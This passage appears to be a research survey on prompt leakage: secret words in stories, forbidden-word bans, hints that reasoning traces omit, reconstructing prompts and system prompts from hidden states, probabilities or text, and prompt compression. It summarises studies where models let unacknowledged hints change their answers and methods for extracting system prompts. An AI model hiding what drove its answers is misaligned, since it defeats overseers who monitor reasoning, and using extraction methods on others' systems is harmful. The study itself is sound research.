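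Short jokes didn't leak the secret, with scores from 46% to 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. For the other four it told a joke about a library, which it also told when it had no secret. Because the jokes varied so little, they couldn't reveal much about the prompt. Jokes as long as the stories did leak for several models, while five-paragraph essays leaked only for Llama. The travel assistant's replies depend mostly on what the customer asks, so its instruction about the merger would probably leak less than a secret does in a story. Nobody has tested this with realistic secrets, and the guessers were all models.

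The decoy moved some of the leakage to another word. For Llama, accuracy on the real secret fell to 51%, while the decoy became identifiable 71% of the time. Accuracy fell by 16 to 19 points for Opus and DeepSeek, but the decoy did not work for Sonnet.

### When the forbidden word appears

The secret words were rarely the obvious next word in a story, which may be why models never wrote them. A ban is harder to follow when the forbidden word is the natural answer. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2,500 prompts that each call for one word, such as "The capital of France is", and forbade the expected answer by name.

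Rana's measure of the temptation is semantic pressure, $P_0$, the probability that the model would answer with the word if nothing forbade it. In 40,000 answers, the model used the forbidden word 5% of the time when $P_0$ was below 0.2 and 44% of the time when it was 0.8 or more. The fitted curve is

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}$$

although individual prompts vary widely around it. In Zhu's terms, the ban is mostly redundant at low pressure and underpowered at high pressure, where it lowers the use of the word by at least 36 percentage points but still often fails.

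Rana attributes the failures to semantic pressure outweighing the pressure of the instruction. Each layer of the network has an attention step and a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately. In the last layers, the feed-forward networks raised the forbidden word's score and attention lowered it. When the ban failed on high-pressure prompts, the final feed-forward network added 12.4 to the score and attention subtracted 0.8. When the ban worked, they added 9.7 and subtracted 1.2. To check that these layers matter, Rana took prompts where the ban had worked and replaced the hidden state after the last layer with the one from a run without the ban. The forbidden word's probability rose by 0.38.

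Naming a forbidden word can also make it more likely. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where it failed and 13% of those where it worked, or about one prompt in six overall. In another 40% of the failures, the ban clearly lowered the probability, but not by enough. Rana suggests describing what to avoid without naming it, but did not test this. It might help with the prompts where the ban raised the word's probability.

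#### Ironic rebound

People told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one, an effect that psychologists call ironic rebound. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for it in nine open models. A typical prompt asks for a text about farm animals, forbids the word "sheep", and continues with filler of varying length. They measured the forbidden word's probability after the filler and compared it with the average after the longest fillers:

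$$\Delta = \log_2 p(\text{word after this filler}) - \text{average of } \log_2 p(\text{word after the longest fillers})$$

In most of the models, the word was much more probable just after the ban, especially when the filler was on the same topic. GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, with little or no rebound.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ban, because both prompts contain it. A word that has just occurred is often more likely to occur again, and "I saw some sheep" might also have raised the probability. A better baseline would mention the word without forbidding it.

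The probabilities are also a weak guide to what a model would write. A rise of 10 bits makes a word about a thousand times more likely, but a word that goes from one in a billion to one in a million would still almost never appear. Mann and colleagues acknowledge that probabilities may not reflect what happens in complete replies.

Mann and colleagues also switched off attention heads one at a time in Llama 3 8B. Heads in the early layers tended to suppress the forbidden word, while some in the middle layers made it more likely. Rana also found signs of opposing effects, but in the last layers of a different model. There, most of the increase in the word's likelihood came from the feed-forward networks, which Mann and colleagues didn't test.

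Tests of actual text are more reassuring. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) tested models on Taboo in Italian, a game in which the player describes a word without using the related words listed on the card. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't mention the listed words, and in 91.2% when the prompt named and banned them. GPT-OSS-20B reached 97.4% with reasoning on and 72.2% with it off. A description leaves room to choose other words, whereas Rana's model had to give a one-word answer and often had no good alternative. For most writing, then, naming a forbidden word probably does much more good than harm.

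### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Suppose the customer adds, "A friend in the travel business says this is refundable," and the assistant now answers "Yes." The friend's opinion changed the answer, but the assistant's reasoning trace covers the fare rules and has no mention of the friend.

Researchers study this by asking a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they count the hint as influential and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

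*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open models and 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and also varied by type of hint.

| Hint | Cases where it changed the answer | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
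| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Young's acknowledgment rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the earlier one, but Young's hints were more explicit and the judging differed. The figures therefore don't show that models became more open about using hints between 2025 and 2026.

The choice of judge alone can change the result. Young's main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. A procedure that first accepted any matching keyword gave an acknowledgment rate of 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%, and 97.3% instead of 53.9% when the hint was the professor's opinion. Much of the reasoning evidently mentioned the professor without treating the opinion as a reason for the answer.

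Some of the switches may also have happened by chance, since Young ran each question only once without a hint. Reordering the options, which adds no text that could influence the model, produced 186 switches to the target answer. If other hints had a similar number of chance switches, over a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row could be due to chance, and the reasoning in those cases would have had no influence to acknowledge.

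By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in their answer text in 28.6%, so readers who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this gap as suppression, but the prompt asked only for an option, so the models may have just kept their answers short.

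#### Mentioning a preference and deciding to follow it

A model's reasoning can also mention a hint without showing that the model acted on it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open models information about a person's preferences, such as political views, and asked them a related question. They counted reasoning only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer.

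All 15 models mentioned that decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when they were given a summary that stated it. They also mentioned it less often when the same text came from a tool instead of the user's message. The gap between tool and user message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. An assistant that looks up a customer's file may therefore say less about the file's influence than it would if the customer had pasted in the same text.

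An answer could match the preference without being caused by it. Each scenario appeared with both opposing preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match half the time. The actual rates were 43% to 58%. Gema and colleagues removed cases where the model took a firm position without the cue, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

#### A definition without hints

Planting hints tests only the influences that a researcher thinks of. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a more general criterion. With $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the reasoning and $A$ for the answer, the reasoning is complete if

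$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

This means that once someone has read the reasoning, also reading the prompt would not help them predict the answer. Jia and colleagues also require that the reasoning leave little uncertainty about the answer (low $H(A \mid C)$) and that changing the reasoning change the answer.

Reasoning can meet all of these requirements without mentioning the hint. If the friend's opinion leads the assistant to misread the fare rules and conclude "so the booking is refundable", the reasoning determines the answer, and the prompt has no further effect on it. The definition excludes cases where the prompt affects the answer without going through the reasoning, but it still allows the prompt to influence the reasoning without being acknowledged.

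Jia and colleagues checked their measures on two models. Qwen3-8B acknowledged influential hints 89.4% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time. Measures based on entropy and on how sensitive the answer is to each token ranked the models in the same order as these rates. A measure that compared answers with and without access to the reasoning reversed the order, and another became unreliable when the model gave its answer a probability near 1. Ranking two models correctly is only weak evidence that a measure works.

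### Must faithful reasoning name the hint?

Many researchers call reasoning unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A short text can't record everything a network computes, so reasoning can contribute to an answer even if it omits one of the causes.

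Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can change an answer. They took reasoning $c_h$ that a model had written with the hint and gave it to the model with the original prompt $x$, which had no hint. With $c$ for the reasoning written without the hint and $p_h$ for the probability of the hinted answer, the indirect effect is the average of

$$p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

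When the hint was a professor's opinion, swapping the reasoning had an effect clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. Swapping it should make no difference if the reasoning is only a justification added afterwards. Results for two larger models were mixed.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how a hint can change a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. They took reasoning influenced by an unmentioned hint, gave its first few sentences to a model without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times, then repeated this with progressively more sentences. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was also 30% less frequent in hinted reasoning. The hint seems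 to bias many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider.

Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They sampled many reasoning traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces mentions the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, with the professor's opinion as the hint, this chance reached almost 0.9 with 16 samples. They conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is due to a lack of space. But if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time. A user normally sees one trace, which in this example would omit the hint 87% of the time.

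Zaman and Srivastava answer that luck should make the curve rise for every type of hint, whereas it stayed almost flat for metadata and visual markers in the small models. But it would also stay flat if the models almost never mentioned those hints, however many samples one took. Also, only 36% of the traces that the judge model marked as mentioning the hint really did, and more samples give it more chances to make that mistake. They repeated two of their other tests using only traces that contained no words from the hint and got the same results, but they don't report doing so for this test.

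The mediation results show that reasoning can help produce an answer even when it leaves out a hint. The omission can still do harm, because a customer who reads a plausible discussion of fare rules can't tell that a friend's remark changed the answer, even if every sentence of that discussion helped to produce it.

Even when a model mentions a cue, its reasoning doesn't necessarily affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each reasoning step changed the chances of the final answer in Qwen3-1.7B. When the prompt contained a cue, most reasoning traces had no step with a substantial effect, even among steps that mentioned the cue. However, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models on cues that they had to decode, and the models tended to describe the decoding even when they could have done it silently,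 which helps people who monitor reasoning.

### Secrets, forbidden words and hints compared

Influence, visible trace and adherence come apart differently in each case.

| Case | Influence | Trace in the output | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word in a story | The secret changes the theme, towards or away from the word | Related images, or a conspicuous lack of them | Models avoid the word itself but often hint at it |
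| Forbidden word that appears | The ban usually makes the word less likely, and sometimes likelier | The word itself, which may come from the question and not from the ban | Broken, even if the ban lowered the risk |
| Unmentioned hint | The hint changes the answer | The chosen option, which doesn't reveal why the model chose it | Usually not applicable, since a hint is not an instruction |

The travel company could search its replies for the forbidden word "merger", but that would miss a reply that drifts into talk of change and uncertainty. To detect that drift, the company would have to compare many replies written with and without the instruction. To find out whether the friend's remark produced the "Yes", it would have to delete the remark and run the request again several times.

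## Recovering a prompt from its output, and shortening it without changing the output

The travel company can delete the friend's remark and run the request again because it has the prompt. Someone who has only the reply can't do this, but can try to reconstruct the prompt, and the success rate gives some idea of how much of the prompt reached the reply. Researchers have tried to reconstruct prompts from hidden states, next-token probabilities and the text of replies. Research on prompt compression instead tests how much of a prompt can be left out without changing the answer.

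### Hidden states

A function is injective if it never gives the same result for two different inputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the step from a prompt to its hidden state almost surely has this property. With $r(s)$ for the hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$,

$$s \neq s' \implies r(s) \neq r(s')$$

Some individual operations inside a transformer lose information. One of them rescales vectors to a standard size, so two vectors that differ only in length become identical. The theorem can still hold because only the vectors that prompts produce need to stay distinct.

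The proof treats the distance between two prompts' states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve has no area. It isn't zero everywhere, because for any two different prompts some parameters produce different states, for instance by making an attention head attend to the first token that differs. Training starts from random parameters, which have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that a finite number of ordinary training steps can't move the model into such a set.

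The theorem assumes smooth components and starting values from a continuous distribution. Two prompts can still collide if someone deliberately gives two tokens identical vectors.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so they can represent only a limited number of states. In Qwen2.5-3B, a hidden state has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits in total. The vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, so an arbitrary prompt takes about 17 bits per token. Beyond about 1,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than states, so some prompts must share a state. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, though, so the calculation doesn't show that any two prompts people write would share one.

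Nikolaou and colleagues compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any of the models they tested. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. They also found none in versions of several models with heavily rounded parameters, which the theorem doesn't cover.

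In practice, one can recover a prompt exactly from the states at every position. Each state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so one can try tokens in the first position until the state matches, keep that token, and move on to the second. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about a million attempts, while there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts. The method recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. The theorem implies that the last state alone is enough, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it to future work.

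Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with their own method. Searching longer and checking five times as many candidate tokens raised this to 97.5%. Most errors were in common function words, whose vectors have many close neighbours, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. The method of Nikolaou and colleagues reached 100% in the same study, so the errors came from the search and not from missing information.

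### Next-token probabilities

A model computes its next-token probabilities from the last hidden state $h$ and a fixed vector $w_i$ for each token $i$ in the vocabulary. For any two tokens,

$$\log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i - w_j) \cdot h$$

Each ratio of probabilities therefore gives a linear equation in the entries of $h$, and a few thousand ratios are normally enough to determine $h$ completely. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used this to compress the probabilities from many steps of a reply, then trained a second model to recover the prompt from them. The table gives the share of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that the second model recovered exactly.

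| Evidence | Prompts like those in training | Code prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities at 1 step | 24.3% | 3.2% |
| Probabilities at 16 steps | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| Probabilities at 32 steps | 47.0% | 59.6% |
| Probabilities at 64 steps | 51.1% | 60.5% |
| Text only (earlier method) | 21.1% | 16.9% |

The abstract reports that recovery of code prompts rose from 17% to 60%. The 17% comes from a method that used only text, while the new one used probabilities, so the rise reflects the extra information as well as a better method. The best earlier method that used probabilities recovered 8.2% of the code prompts.

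Longer replies make a prompt easier to recover because some parts of the prompt don't affect the probabilities until later in the reply. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt could be recovered only when the reply reached "fear".

The rate also depends heavily on the prompt and the model. It was 13.0% for a set of conversational prompts and 21.6% for code prompts to the newer Llama 3 Instruct. System prompts were much harder to recover. Reconstructions averaged 34 to 38 for two sets of system prompts and 93 for the code prompts, on a score for shared tokens where 100 is a perfect match. Nazir and colleagues think system prompts are harder to recover because training discourages models from revealing them.

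*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) searches for the prompt without training a second model. The method represents each unknown token as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary and adjusts the weights until the resulting probabilities approach the observed ones. It then checks whether the tokens with the highest weights reproduce the observed probabilities. Whenever they did, they were the original prompt, as one would expect if different prompts give different states.

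With several restarts, the search recovered natural sequences of up to 17 tokens, but success fell quickly with length. For a model with 33 million parameters, it found every random prompt of three tokens but only 13.6% of those with ten. For Qwen2.5-3B, the largest model in the study, it found none with ten. When tested on prompts of 15 to 24 tokens containing invented personal data, it recovered no complete prompts and less than 1% of the private tokens.

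Skapars and colleagues also varied how much of the output the search could use. The table shows how often the search recovered the exact prompt in the 33-million-parameter model, for random prompts of one to three tokens.

| Known for each output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token only | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Score of the top token | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
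| Scores of the top 100 tokens | 91.8% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Scores of all 50,257 tokens | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

The full scores at a single step were far more useful for recovering the prompt than 100 tokens of text. In the bottom row, recovery falls as the evidence grows. Extra evidence can't remove information about the prompt, so the decline must come from the search, which had only 1,000 steps to match a more complicated target. A recovery rate is only a lower limit on how much information about the prompt the evidence contains, so the evidence may contain some even when reconstruction fails.

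### Text alone

The theorem about hidden states doesn't mean that a prompt can be recovered from its reply, because sampling discards most of what distinguishes one state from another. Suppose one customer's complaint gives "No" a probability of 0.96 and another's gives it 0.97. The two hidden states differ, but both customers will most likely receive "No".

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while the five digits of TK48213 alone take 16.6 bits to specify. No method can reliably recover the number from "No", however good its model of the assistant. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two prompts, "3-1" and "1+1", that both produce "2".

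Longer replies narrow down the prompt's meaning, but usually not its wording. Ye and colleagues trained an encoder that converts replies from Llama 2 7B Chat into vectors, which the same model then uses to write a likely prompt. The encoder received one reply for each user prompt, and eight replies to different questions for each system prompt.

| | Recovered exactly | Similarity of meaning, judged by GPT-4o (out of 100) |
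|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 10.43% | 74.5 |
| System prompts | 0.40% | 94.2 |

The 0.40% is two system prompts out of 500. System prompts are long and affect every reply, so eight replies can be enough to work out what the instructions are about but not to determine their exact wording. These system prompts were easier to recover than an unfamiliar one would be, because GPT-3.5 had written them all and the encoder had trained on 15,000 others from the same set.

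In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (July 2026) trained a model to predict each token from those that follow it, so that it can continue from the start of a reply back into the prompt. Again using only text, they reported an "exact" score of 64.77 for prompts to Qwen3-0.6B Chat and 17 for prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, which splits text into different tokens.

The "exact" score of 64.77 may be the share of individual tokens that match, which is much easier to achieve than recovering whole prompts. It is probably not the percentage of prompts recovered perfectly, because each of those would score 100 on token F1, the measure of shared tokens. The average F1 would then be at least 64.77, but the reported F1 is 63.64.

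When Suhail and colleagues gave the reconstructed prompts back to the model, the new replies had an average embedding similarity of 88 out of 100 to the originals. A wrong reconstruction can therefore explain the reply well, and a reader could not tell from the text which prompt was the real one. Choosing between known candidates is easier, as with the secret words in stories.

### The limits of compression

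A compressor shortens a prompt before the model reads it. Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, describe the trade-off with rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with compression when some loss is acceptable. Let $X$ be the original prompt, $M$ the shortened one, $Q$ the question that comes with it and $Y$ the correct answer. The rate is the average share of the prompt that remains:

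$$\text{rate} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{length of } M}{\text{length of } X}\right]$$

Distortion measures how badly the model answers from the shortened prompt. One version is the average of

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{P(Y \mid M, Q)}$$

Suppose a compressor reduces the 300-word complaint to the six words "Saver rate: no refund after booking". The rate is about 2%. If the model still answers "No" with probability 0.96, the distortion is 0.06 bits. If the compressor instead removes only that line and the probability falls to 0.24, the rate is 98% and the distortion is 2.06 bits.

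The limit is the lowest distortion that any compressor could achieve at a given rate. To find it, Nagle and colleagues list every shorter version of every prompt, with its rate and its distortion. They then put a price $\lambda$ on length and choose, for each prompt, the version with the lowest value of

$$\text{distortion} + \lambda \times \text{rate}$$

A larger penalty on length leads to shorter prompts, so varying the penalty traces out the whole trade-off between prompt length and distortion. In most of rate-distortion theory, one designs both the compressor and the decoder, but here the decoder is a fixed language model.

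#### Knowing the question

The compressor can drop the drilling, the pool and the receptionist if the customer's next question is known to be about a refund, but it has to keep them if the question might be about compensation for the noise.

Nagle and colleagues measured this gain with strings of four to ten binary digits and seven questions, such as whether the string was a palindrome. Most existing methods were far from the limit. Only one method, which they developed themselves, did better than the best possible compressor that isn't given the question. Their method is given the question and shortens some prompts more than others.

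They also tested ten short English prompts with four questions each, and considered only shortened versions made by deleting tokens. A 15-token prompt has 32,768 such versions, since each token can be kept or deleted. With the best versions, the model answered much better than with the full prompts, while using about 70% fewer tokens when the compressor had access to the question and 40% fewer when it didn't. All the practical methods fell well short of both limits.

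Part of that gap may be impossible to close. The calculation chooses each version by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones, which a compressor in actual use doesn't have. With thousands of versions to choose from, some will lead the model to the right answer by luck. A compressor that is given the question could also work out the answer itself and pass on only what makes the model give it. For the refund question, the single word "nonrefundable" might be enough. The limit then measures how few tokens it takes to convey an answer, and very little of the original prompt needs to remain.

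Measuring distortion against the correct answer also allows a shortened prompt to score better than the full one. *DAC* (2025) instead aims to keep the probabilities of the model's outputs close to those with the full prompt. By that standard, a shortened prompt that corrects a mistake the model makes with the full prompt would count as distorting the output. DAC's definition is therefore better for shortening a prompt without changing the output.

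#### Practical compression

Many compressors delete the tokens that a language model finds easiest to predict. *The Perplexity Paradox* (2026) points out that how predictable a token is differs from how much the task needs it. TK48213 is very hard to predict, so such a compressor would tend to keep it, although it isn't needed to answer the refund question. Deleting predictable tokens worked well for one of Nagle's questions about binary strings, where the digits that were hard to predict were also the ones needed to answer it.

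Another approach is to have a model rewrite the material. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) tested this by having a small model summarise financial documents for a larger one, which then answered questions about them. Telling the small model to be more concise saved tokens but hardly changed the answers' accuracy or the estimated mutual information between the document and its summary. The longer summaries evidently contained words the larger model didn't need.

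A shorter prompt doesn't always cost less to run, because the reply may get longer and output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens. Johnson and Lee tested this in a randomised trial with 358 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported in *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (2026). The instructions came from a working system of AI agents run by Johnson's company. Keeping about half of each instruction reduced the average cost by 27.9%, while keeping a fifth raised it by 1.8%.

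With a fifth of the instruction, the replies were 3% longer on average. At a price ratio of five to one, that increase and the 1.8% imply that input made up only about 1% or 2% of the original cost. Halving the input could save at most 1%, so nearly all of the 27.9% must have come from shorter replies. Some of that saving may be due to chance, because each condition had only about 60 runs and used different instructions. If compression caused the shorter replies, it changed the output substantially. Johnson and Lee compared replies by embedding similarity, which can miss the loss of an important detail.

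### Removable but recoverable, necessary but unrecoverable

Reconstruction involves looking for prompts that could have produced a given output, while compression involves shortening a prompt and checking whether the output stays the same. Part of a prompt can be recoverable from the output even if removing it wouldn't change the output, or it can affect the output without being recoverable from it.

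If the customer gives the booking number twice and the reply quotes it, either mention can be deleted without changing the output, but a reader can still recover the exact number from the reply.

When the reply is "No", it depends on the pasted line about the Saver rate, but a reader can't recover that line from the one word. Someone who knows the company's rates could infer which rate applied, but not how the line was worded or that the customer had pasted it.

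How much of a prompt can be recovered also depends on what one can observe. The part of the complaint about the receptionist can be deleted without changing the answer "No", and it can't be recovered from that answer. It could be recovered word for word from the hidden states at every position, unless a compressor deleted it before the model read the prompt.

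## How much information a yes/no or one-word answer can carry

Suppose the travel company wants software to issue a refund whenever the assistant answers "yes". The software can't act on a paragraph, so the company has to reduce each reply to a few bits. The company can ask for a short answer, restrict the tokens the model may write, or ignore the written answer and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

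### Asking, restricting and reading

Asking the model for a short answer is the simplest method, but the model may still write "It depends on your fare." Such failures are rare for easy questions. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only," and 99.5% of the replies contained a usable answer. Only 0.3% of those answers came from replies of more than one word.

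Constrained decoding makes an invalid reply impossible. Before each token, software works out which tokens the required format allows, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. With $A$ for the set of allowed tokens and $p(a)$ for the model's own probability of token $a$, the new probability of an allowed token is

$$q(a) = \frac{p(a)}{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \sum_{a' \in A} p(a')$$

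*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls $\alpha$ the feasible mass. Suppose the assistant would begin its reply with "I'm" 90% of the time, "No" 6% and "Yes" 4%. If only "Yes" and "No" are allowed, the feasible mass is 0.10 and the assistant answers "Yes" 40% of the time. If nearly all the replies beginning with "I'm" would have gone on to refuse the refund, the constraint has reduced an almost certain refusal to a 60% chance of one.

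Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion at each step as $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 3.3 bits here, and the distortions add up in longer formats such as JSON. In one example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and put the answer in a JSON field. With constrained decoding, it wrote 27 instead of 14. They attribute this error to low feasible mass, but 27 is the value of 2x − 1, so the model may instead have had no room to finish the algebra.

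Their remedy is to let the model write an unrestricted draft first, then apply the constraint with the draft in the context. This raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 15.2% to 39.0%. A draft increases the probability the model gives to outputs the constraint allows, and it also lets the model work out the answer, so the gain doesn't show which effect mattered more.

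The third method turns the raw scores of "yes" and "no" into probabilities with the sampling formula, at temperature 1 and ignoring all other tokens. The resulting probability of "yes", $S$, is a graded number, so it can carry more than one bit. For example, $S$ differs between two complaints that give "No" probabilities of 0.96 and 0.97, although both would usually get the same written answer. Rounded to the nearest hundredth, $S$ has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits, but it carries much less if most of the values are close to 0 or 1.

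Many services hide these probabilities. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, use a setting in some interfaces that adds a constant to a chosen token's score. To test whether $S$ is at least $t$, one adds

$$b = -\ln \frac{t}{1-t}$$

to the score of "yes". For a threshold of 0.8, this means subtracting 1.39. If the model can write only the two answers and always picks the higher score, it now writes "yes" exactly when $S$ is at least 0.8. Seven such queries, each halving the remaining range, narrow $S$ to an interval of 1/128. Each query returns at most one bit, so the graded number arrives one bit at a time.

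Plaud and colleagues test each question only once, with thresholds that vary between questions. Over a whole dataset, this is enough to estimate how far the model's confidence differs from its accuracy, though it doesn't reveal the probability for any single question. In their tests on four small open models, a method that first recovered the individual probabilities needed four or five queries per question to do as well.

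### The one-bit ceiling

For an answer that is "yes" with probability $p$ and "no" otherwise, the entropy formula becomes

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

The entropy of a yes/no answer is 1 bit when the probability $p$ of "yes" is 0.5, 0.72 bits when $p$ is 0.8, and 0.08 bits when $p$ is 0.99. The values are the same if $p$ is the probability of "no" instead.

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the output, so an answer can carry at most $H(p)$ bits about the prompt on average. This limit depends only on how often each answer occurs. If the assistant says "no" to 99% of customers, each answer carries at most 0.08 bits on average, whether the complaint has 300 words or fills a million-token context window. A hundred such answers together carry at most 8.1 bits, about as much as eight coin tosses.

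A single yes/no answer can still have a prompt value far above one bit, even though such answers carry at most one bit on average. Suppose the prompt includes a note that a manager has approved the refund, and this note raises the probability of "yes" from 0.01 to 0.99. The value of the note for "yes" is then $\log_2(0.99/0.01)$, or about 6.6 bits.

The note's value, averaged over the two answers to this prompt, is still above the ceiling. Its value for "no" is −6.6 bits, but that answer now occurs only 1% of the time, so the average is 6.5 bits. The ceiling applies to the average over all prompts and both answers, with the overall rate of "yes" as the baseline. If that rate is 0.01, at most one request in 99 can contain the note, because prompts with the note produce "yes" 99% of the time.

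The table assumes that exactly one in 99 does and that all other requests get "no".

| Request and answer | How often | Value in bits | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note, "yes" | 1.00% | 6.63 | 0.066 |
| Note, "no" | 0.01% | −6.63 | −0.001 |
| No note, "no" | 98.99% | 0.01 | 0.014 |

The contributions add up to 0.08 bits. From a "yes", a reader learns that this was the one request in 99 with the note, which is worth 6.6 bits, but nearly all the other answers reveal almost nothing. Pass notes that the simple version of prompt value has the same form as pointwise mutual information, the quantity in the third column, whose average is mutual information. With a different baseline the average has no such limit, so the assistant that always answers "No" could score 10 bits against an empty prompt.

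### One word from a whole vocabulary

A one-word answer can carry 10 bits if it is equally likely to be any of 1,024 words. In practice, models tend to give the same few words, so their answers usually carry less.

Parikh's census began in July 2026 with 44 models and 31 prompts. The October version has 105 models and 96 prompts, nearly all of which ask for a member of a category. The plan was to collect eight answers from each model to each prompt, with no system prompt and a requested temperature of 1. The table shows the most common answer across all models to each of four prompts.

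| Prompt | Most common answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Name a desert | Sahara | 99% |
| Name a tree | oak | 95% |
| Pick a word | serendipity | 46% |
| Name a virtue | honesty | 23% |

For 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses, and the median share of the top answer across prompts was 58%. "Pick a word" allows any English word, but its 816 answers contained only 122 different words. The entropy would have been 6.9 bits if those words had been equally common, but the published counts for the five most common words show that it was at most about 4.5 bits.

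Part of that variety comes from differences between models, so a single model's answers are usually even more predictable. Parikh measured the entropy of answers from OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, at several stages of training. It averaged 3.19 bits before any training as an assistant, 1.35 after training on example conversations and 1.09 at the end. Some of the first drop reflects the model learning to answer questions at all. Even before assistant training, when the model had to choose among the most popular answers to a prompt, it ranked the most common one first for 68% of the prompts.

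People's answers vary more than the models' do. For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with published records of the first example American students gave when asked to list members of a category. On average, the top answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students said "oak" first. The comparison is rough because the students were listing as many examples as they could and the records date from around 2004.

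#### Whether the length limit caused it

Parikh also ran the prompts without asking for a one-word answer and recorded the first definite answer in each reply. The shares of the top answers hardly changed.

| Answer | With the one-word limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| oak | 94% | 95% |
| rose | 93% | 85% |
| apple | 83% | 84% |
| blue | 81% | 77% |

So the one-word limit did not cause the concentration in answers like these, but it did affect names of people. When the models were asked for a painter in one word, 59% of the answers were "Picasso". Without the limit, the most common answer was Vincent van Gogh, whose name is usually written with more than one word. The limit also affected comparisons between models. When models were ranked by how unusual their answers were, the one-word ranking correlated only moderately (0.58) with the ranking from the free replies.

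These figures are for prompts that contain almost nothing besides the question. Other text can change the answer, and an answer that varies with the prompt can carry more information about it. For example, a mention of yellow led GPT-4o to choose the job of school bus driver. Even a synonym can change the answer. "Diamond" made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone", but 88% when 44 of the models were asked for a precious stone.

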